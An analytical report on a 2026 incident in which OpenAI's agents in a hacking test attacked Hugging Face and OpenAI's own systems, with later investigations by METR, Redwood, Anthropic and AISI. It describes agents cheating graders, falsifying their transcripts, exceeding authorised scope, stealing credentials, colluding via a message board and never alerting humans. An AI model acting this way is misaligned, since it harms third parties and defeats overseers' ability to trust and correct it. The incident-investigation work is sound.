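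Detection therefore worked to some extent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly counts failures to act alongside the warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI had no effective rule about when an alert obliges someone to stop a run and tell a particular person. The on-call staff had some excuse, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an attack can look like a normal part of the test. The threshold should therefore depend on where the agent is acting. An agent that attacks a service next to its assigned target has left the test, even if the two attacks look similar in a security log.

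Before OpenAI ran the tests again, somebody should also have had to explain what the agents had done with their administrator rights. OpenAI had saved Artifactory's storage, which presumably contained many of the agents' messages, but it restarted the tests two days later.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

After agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. This alert finally led to an investigation, although it did not directly concern Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

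Most of the serious damage to OpenAI's systems that day happened between those two times. From 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, gained full control of a machine outside their test environment, and created an administrator account. Some of them ran on a different research model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and they used material that the earlier agents had left behind. Restricting the first model alone would not have prevented this damage.

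Under a rule adopted since the intrusion, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something serious. Responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had staff followed this rule on 19 July, they would probably have stopped the runs by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets. But OpenAI describes the rule as applying to alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and this alert came from a conventional security tool.

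The rule's main merit is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. But the same failure could happen again if responders treat an accurate alert, like the one in June, as a false alarm because what it flagged is "normal for a hacking test".

In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, as well as tools to find and stop every run of a given kind. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

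### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face found the intruders itself, using a language model to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after it cut the intruders off, described an AI agent system that appeared to be built on security-research software. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was involved.

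The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company seems to have considered that the agents might be OpenAI's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an account on another company's service, where the agents had been storing material. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service.

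If Hugging Face had found that address by 17 July, comparing technical details during the first contact could have confirmed the connection three days sooner. A developer that tests hacking agents should also search its own logs whenever someone reports an attack by unidentified agents. OpenAI's responders preserved the outside account's files before removing them, and without those files, finding the connection might have taken much longer.

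Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face and then says that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This could mislead, because the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face had published its disclosure.

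On 13 and 26 May, agents in other OpenAI training runs used Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether anyone told Hugging Face at the time.

### What each company could know

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's forensic account. The account depended partly on luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's team managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The team matched these logs against Hugging Face's own records and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters.

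Hugging Face used AI models to read so many records quickly. It began with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

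| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Its platform's records and the recovered logs | The agents' transcripts |
| When did it begin? | The first recovered action, on 9 July | Records of training and testing since April |
| Who was responsible? | Unknown until OpenAI got in touch | Records linking each run to a model and a test |
| Why did they do it? | Inferences from the files they took | The chain of thought and the agents' messages |
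| Why were the models inclined to do it? | None | Training runs, rewards and earlier versions of the models |

Hugging Face's evidence was most useful for establishing how far the intrusion had gone. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to hacking tests. They also read records of searches and, as Dubach notes, reached an internal database, credentials and private code. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to users. Dubach warns that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't have altered any software, since they had obtained write access.

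The agents' purpose was harder to determine from outside. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI said much the same on 21 July. But in its August blog post, OpenAI reported that most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. They believed the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answers, so many kept attacking Hugging Face in the hope of passing that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The outside investigators likewise concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked.

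Both explanations fit the files that the agents took, and an outsider would need to see the agents' reasoning or messages to choose between the two. The right fix depends on the explanation, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would remove the reason to steal them but would not stop agents from trying to trick a grader. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the blog post, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

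### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI reviewed transcripts from millions of training and test runs. It named four patterns of misaligned behaviour as contributing causes and said that its safeguards did not cover the test.

The first pattern is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to recreate a software library got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during training. That makes it harder to accept the report's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario", because even if the exact combination of circumstances was rare, training had been rewarding behavior that was a main part of it.

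The second pattern is persistence with tasks that may be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. If that share counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also used the message board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Unsolved tasks probably take more reasoning, so these figures don't show whether the difficulty or the extra time mattered more. A counterfactual test could separate the two effects by giving agents the same reasoning limit on both kinds of task.

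The third is unauthorised communication, which OpenAI believes developed from training models to work in teams. The fourth is agents adopting one another's goals. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

That example is hard to classify as a mistake or misalignment. The agent recognised that the action fell outside its task, which points to misalignment, but it may then have mistaken another agent's message for permission. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join. The blog post contains only short excerpts that OpenAI chose, so readers cannot tell how common either response was.

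In tests after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and system prompt it uses in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the comparison doesn't show which of these safeguards caused the drop.

OpenAI also calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, which did not cover these tests in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at catching the same behaviour. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

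### Corrections and missing rules

OpenAI's corrective plan has four parts:

- **Isolation:** High-risk tests lose every direct or indirect route to the internet, except where a particular task needs a controlled service for saved web content.
- **Monitoring:** Chain-of-thought monitors cover all training by reinforcement and all testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.
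- **Training:** Models earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and learn to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
- **Incident response:** New rules will set out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who decides on a shutdown, a restart or a notice to those affected.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement training of the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

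The plan contains much less about who keeps the records. Agents had tried to alter accounts of their own actions, though OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs used by its graders or monitors. But the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it checked that tool's records afterwards. An investigator would want a fixed retention period and a copy of the records in a system that neither the agents nor the team running the test could change, but the plan doesn't provide for either.

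The model behind most of the intrusion is also evidence. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of models by 23 July and stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. It has kept the models in restricted storage, where they can do no further harm. They remain available for replays, but OpenAI decides who may run one.

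### Investigating oneself

OpenAI described the investigation as thorough, and its report is unusually detailed for a company writing about its own failure, but Forlini noted several omissions. The report does not include the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, although an investigator looking for contributing causes would check their instructions early. It also contains none of the code evidence that Hugging Face published, and it quotes only one message between the agents, while the blog post quotes several.

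OpenAI explains the models' behaviour at length, but the larger omission is that it does not say who decided on 27 June to let the run continue, what they knew, or what pressure they were under. It limits the report to technical lessons and says it is reviewing its response processes separately. In Shappell and Wiegmann's terms for aviation accidents, the report covers the unsafe acts and their preconditions far better than it covers supervision and the organisation.

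Outside participants did not fully make up for this. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its outside lawyers. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's own foundation provided board-level oversight. OpenAI also brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, the response to the compromise that staff found on 5 July, and the slow response on 19 July, so OpenAI alone investigated most of its staff's decisions.

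A coalition of state attorneys general has since demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as released, but OpenAI was using it only internally.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in OpenAI's own report partly support that claim,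 although it is easier to foresee agents misusing an internal service than attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of its openness. Bonta argues that the company's lack of transparency has left the extent of its violations unknown. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state could ask for the records of the decisions in June and July. CrowdStrike's work may be harder to obtain because the firm did it for OpenAI's lawyers.

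## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

On 26 August 2026, the day OpenAI published its technical report, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published their own account of the intrusion. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and worked for METR under contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and why. It does not assess how OpenAI handled the incident, because that was outside the scope the researchers had agreed with the company.

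### The terms

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July, and the investigators started that evening. The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, which brought the total to six. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators could answer seven questions:

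1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The other questions closely match ones METR proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI's addition was reasonable, but there was no corresponding question about how the company's own training had contributed.

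OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package service the agents misused, on 26 June. The investigators focused almost entirely on events from 7 to 13 July. They saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, and none of the messages that agents exchanged in the ten days before the switch. The investigators had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that time.

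The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

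The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Other investigators could easily copy this practice, which shows readers where the evidence is incomplete. However, the statement doesn't cover the changes that the investigators made in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone over several rounds of drafts, and readers cannot identify those changes.

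### Checking the selection of transcripts

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide, so the investigators needed to find out how much of the relevant activity the data covered.

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find intruders quickly, but it tends to miss activity the searcher doesn't already know about.

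The investigators could test the selection of transcripts against the message board, which held agents' messages whether or not OpenAI had handed over those agents' transcripts. OpenAI's copy of the board, made on 20 July, contained about 1.2 million entries written by agents. Most were fragments of files, and after putting these together the investigators had more than 70,000 separate messages and files.

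On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the check with 2,000 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity.

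The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing set because assembling more would take substantial time. By 12 August, OpenAI had collected a fuller set and invited them back. The new set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. It contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing their total to about 1,300.

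They then repeated the check on 100 new messages. An AI agent searched the transcripts and traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. It found a likely author for six more, mostly where the transcript broke off early or a technical reset had erased part of it. It could not trace the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone, with one miss in 100, supports the slightly weaker claim that the true share was at least about 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they estimate that the transcripts they had contained a little over 90 percent of the activity.

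All the messages came from one board, so a sample of any size would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board. The rule for choosing transcripts would have missed it too. The investigators knew that agents had also communicated elsewhere, although their scans suggested that this was a small part of the total.

The wider selection changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, and they did not yet know that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, they would have missed this. A company that provides a selection of records should therefore explain how it chose them, and investigators should check the selection against a separate record.

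### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators needed those times to establish which agent had led and which had followed, but OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available.

The investigators looked for moments when a tool's output included the real time, for example because an agent had checked the computer's clock. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 300, they would date step 250 to 10:15.

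The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the predictions were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to come in clusters and the test mostly measured errors within clusters. The worst prediction was about nine hours off. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates for these were right to within a few minutes.

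That is accurate enough to follow an attack that developed over several days, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. One falsified entry appeared to be older than the message board, and the investigators think the date, the order of the transcript or the classification was wrong. This work was necessary only because the scaffold did not record a time with every action.

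Falsified entries are harder to deal with. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, an agent made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Where agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, their aim was to fool the automatic grader, and the investigators found no sign in those explanations of an attempt to fool people.

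The 7 percent figure is a minimum, because the search that found the 96 cases missed at least one other that the investigators knew about. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified entries, and more skilful falsification would be harder to find. The share of agents that showed an interest in altering their transcripts was 20 percent under a strict definition and about half under looser ones.

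Investigators can check a doubtful transcript against a record that the agent could not change. The message board was only partly suitable because by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. They had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check that day. Hugging Face's logs were a better comparison for events on its own systems.

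### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read 3 million tokens. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person almost a century of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. In each search, the model read every transcript in portions, picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection, followed up some in the transcripts, and wrote summaries. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected passages of the transcripts.

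The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of what came out of some searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures. They also caught the agents making mistakes:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
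- An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might even have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

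The mistake about the malicious change is the most worrying. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. That would consistently make the agents look better than they were, whereas missing data can distort a finding in any direction. The bias matters most when an investigator is deciding whether an agent made a mistake or was misaligned.

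GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack. About 5 percent of the agents were based on it, and they had cooperated with others in activity they knew was unwanted. The investigators did not notice any AI analyst lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected it. Bias seems a more likely problem here than deliberate collusion, since the investigators had direct evidence of bias.

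Giving a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model and comparing the results would have helped. Confidentiality need not have prevented this. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and OpenAI could have done the same with an openly available model. A comparison would not have caught errors that both models make, so people would still have had to read part of the sample in full.

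Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. They are therefore right to be cautious about their findings, particularly anecdotes that nobody checked against the full transcript.

### What they found

Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent were based on the main research model. They shared discoveries, gave each other assignments and persuaded some agents to sacrifice their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the rest. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack was accelerating, more than 90 percent joined in.

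The best evidence about their motive comes from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI analysts could give each agent several labels:

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
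| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose interest in the grader for about 60 agents and interest in solutions or records for about 30, so a substantial minority may have wanted solutions. The categories overlap, because an agent might look at other runs' records to learn how the grader worked. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

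OpenAI gave the same main motive in its August blog post. This is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation and both groups worked from the same company's transcripts.

The chains of thought give clearer evidence of whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Where an agent wrote this and carried on, its behaviour was misaligned. Such statements were easy to find, but the search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it gives no reliable rate.

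A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system and asked the board for permission. An agent called 38148c refused because this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access, although an agent with the same name had found the working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

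No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. A search of the full set found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw nobody to report to. OpenAI's plan to reward agents for reporting broken tasks would address part of this problem, but an agent also needs somewhere to send the report and a person who will read it.

OpenAI had added the question of whether ExploitGym contributed, and the investigators concluded that it did. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be attacked in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to search widely for a way to cheat. If the estimate holds across all 898 tasks, roughly 270 to 360 were impossible, yet OpenAI reported only 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Either the estimate is too high or models had passed some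 impossible tasks by other means. The difference deserves an explanation, because training or testing that gives credit for such passes would encourage the behaviour that led to the attack.

The investigation also found that activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so the shutdown only partly explains how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at once, and by early that day all eleven that the analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs but don't know what. OpenAI's records of when and why each run stopped should settle the question.

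### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR had published a post on how it thought incidents should be investigated, called *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of misalignment incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with outside researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in a May report.

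Some of its questions concern the agents' behaviour. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would look for deception and for collusion between agents. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances.

Other questions concern the causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned corrections would address its cause. The agreement with OpenAI excluded all of these, as well as the questions about worse behaviour and about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

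The access that METR proposed was also much broader than the access it got:

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts of most of the main board's activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers about the incident and the data |
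| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None |

Lack of access to the main model limited the investigation most. The investigators could read that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, but they could not give the same model a solvable task and see whether it still joined the message board. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. This restriction was a sensible precaution in the first days, but it was a weak reason to rule out supervised replays later.

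The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR also said that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner, as this one did. The narrower scope left only OpenAI to examine the questions about training.

### The dispute over independence

Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. Three people had six days to investigate an incident that involved more than a thousand agents. They could not examine how agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether similar things had happened elsewhere. Some denied that the investigation was independent at all, because OpenAI provided the credits, could redact the report, and will decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. In their view, METR should have withdrawn publicly when it could not get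 the access it needed, because taking part helped OpenAI look open.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that a bad experience could make developers less willing to invite outsiders again, and they say this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their answers to the seven questions and argue that early access for outsiders was valuable and set a strong precedent.

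Their admission is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis, but there is little sign that OpenAI controlled the main findings. The investigators reported that more than 90 percent of the agents on the board joined the attack, that none warned a human, and that the company's first selection of transcripts covered at most about a third of the activity. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's version, and OpenAI would have had less reason to assemble a fuller set of transcripts.

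The critics' objection to the scope is stronger. Answering seven questions carefully doesn't make up for excluding an eighth. Accepting these limits once may also have made it easier for another developer to insist on them. METR could reduce that risk by setting minimum conditions for future work, such as access to the main model within a fixed period, and by saying publicly when a company refuses them.

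Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail and granted the outside access voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, see this as the problem because, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the systems, and can work with groups like METR. Such a body would not need to bargain over scope, but it would still have to solve the technical problems that Wijk and colleagues ran into.

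### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, wants outsiders in place before anything goes wrong. It argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Its proposed "embedded evaluators" would have deep and lasting access to a developer and publish assessments of specific safety claims. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had similarly said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The intrusion supports his point, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it.

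Apollo Research also argues that an outsider could examine a company's sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which would protect trade secrets. Developers know their own training runs best, but outside evaluators could build expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it at several companies. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work.

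Embedded evaluators would have avoided several of the difficulties at OpenAI. They would already have known how the company stored its transcripts, and before there was an incident they could have asked it to record the time of every action. They might also have copied the message board before agents gained administrator rights over it.

It is less clear that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff noticed the agents' message board in May and June and allowed the run to continue. An embedded evaluator who noticed it would have needed the authority to raise it with someone who could stop the tests. The arrangement could also increase the pressure METR described, because a group with permanent access has more to lose if it offends the company.

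METR later did two projects at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Neither was an incident investigation, but they give some idea of how such access works. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced much greater access for independent evaluators.

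The second project had that kind of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

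METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement is close to Apollo's idea of an evaluator who sees the sensitive material and reports only the conclusion. Readers must then rely on the evaluator's judgement, which requires a lot of trust in this case because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

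## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: finding causes by replaying incidents

Wijk and colleagues could read what OpenAI's agents wrote but could not run the main model again. Investigators were able to rerun the models in two linked investigations later in 2026. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined why Claude Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project during an AISI test. Both organisations restarted models partway through an incident, changed the information they were given, and counted how often they behaved differently.

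### Searching old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It found three incidents the next day, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had made contact with by then had noticed anything.

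The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents occurred in only six of them. Spot checks would probably have missed all six, since a random sample of 5,000 runs would have had about a one-in-five chance of including any of them.

Even the full review missed an incident, because it relied on an AI agent's search that overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which is to investigate independently, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar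 severity.

Finding the known cases again is a weak test of a search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) of finding all four known cases. Hiding several dozen invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds would be more informative. AISI also searched its records after its own incident, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

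### Four incidents and an open connection

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack.

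| Model | What it did | How it described the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, failed to abort the task, then entered an outsider's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and took user data | Real, but included in the exercise |
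| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside machines, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into an unrelated company's system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is another word for a scaffold). Its main reason was that the models had described real systems as parts of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, which are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing,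 and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

### Changing one condition at a time

Anthropic had the transcripts in July, but much of the evidence for the new judgement came from replays. Its researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen action, edited what came before, and let the model continue. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached a real system. The edits had different effects on the three models the researchers studied in depth.

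| Model | Edits with little effect | Edits that stopped it or nearly did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the network was real: about 45 percent of replays continued with or without it | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet: none continued by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business: 67 percent acted against it, compared with 69 percent before | A notice that access was not permitted: 23 percent. A direct prohibition from the operator: none |
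| Internal research model | Neutral words added to its reasoning: it stopped in 14 percent of replays, compared with 5.5 percent before | Words in its reasoning stating that the target was real: it stopped in every replay |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It had wrongly assumed it had permission, and correcting that assumption mostly stopped the attack. For this model, stating the scope clearly would probably have prevented the incident.

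Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 percent of the time. Adding evidence of a real network raised this to 88 percent but made it no less likely to go ahead. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result on its own, they judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way only three times, or in about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it seldom did so while it had a task to finish.

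A reminder of the task's scope was less effective once Mythos 5 had taken a few more turns. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have very little effect by the end.

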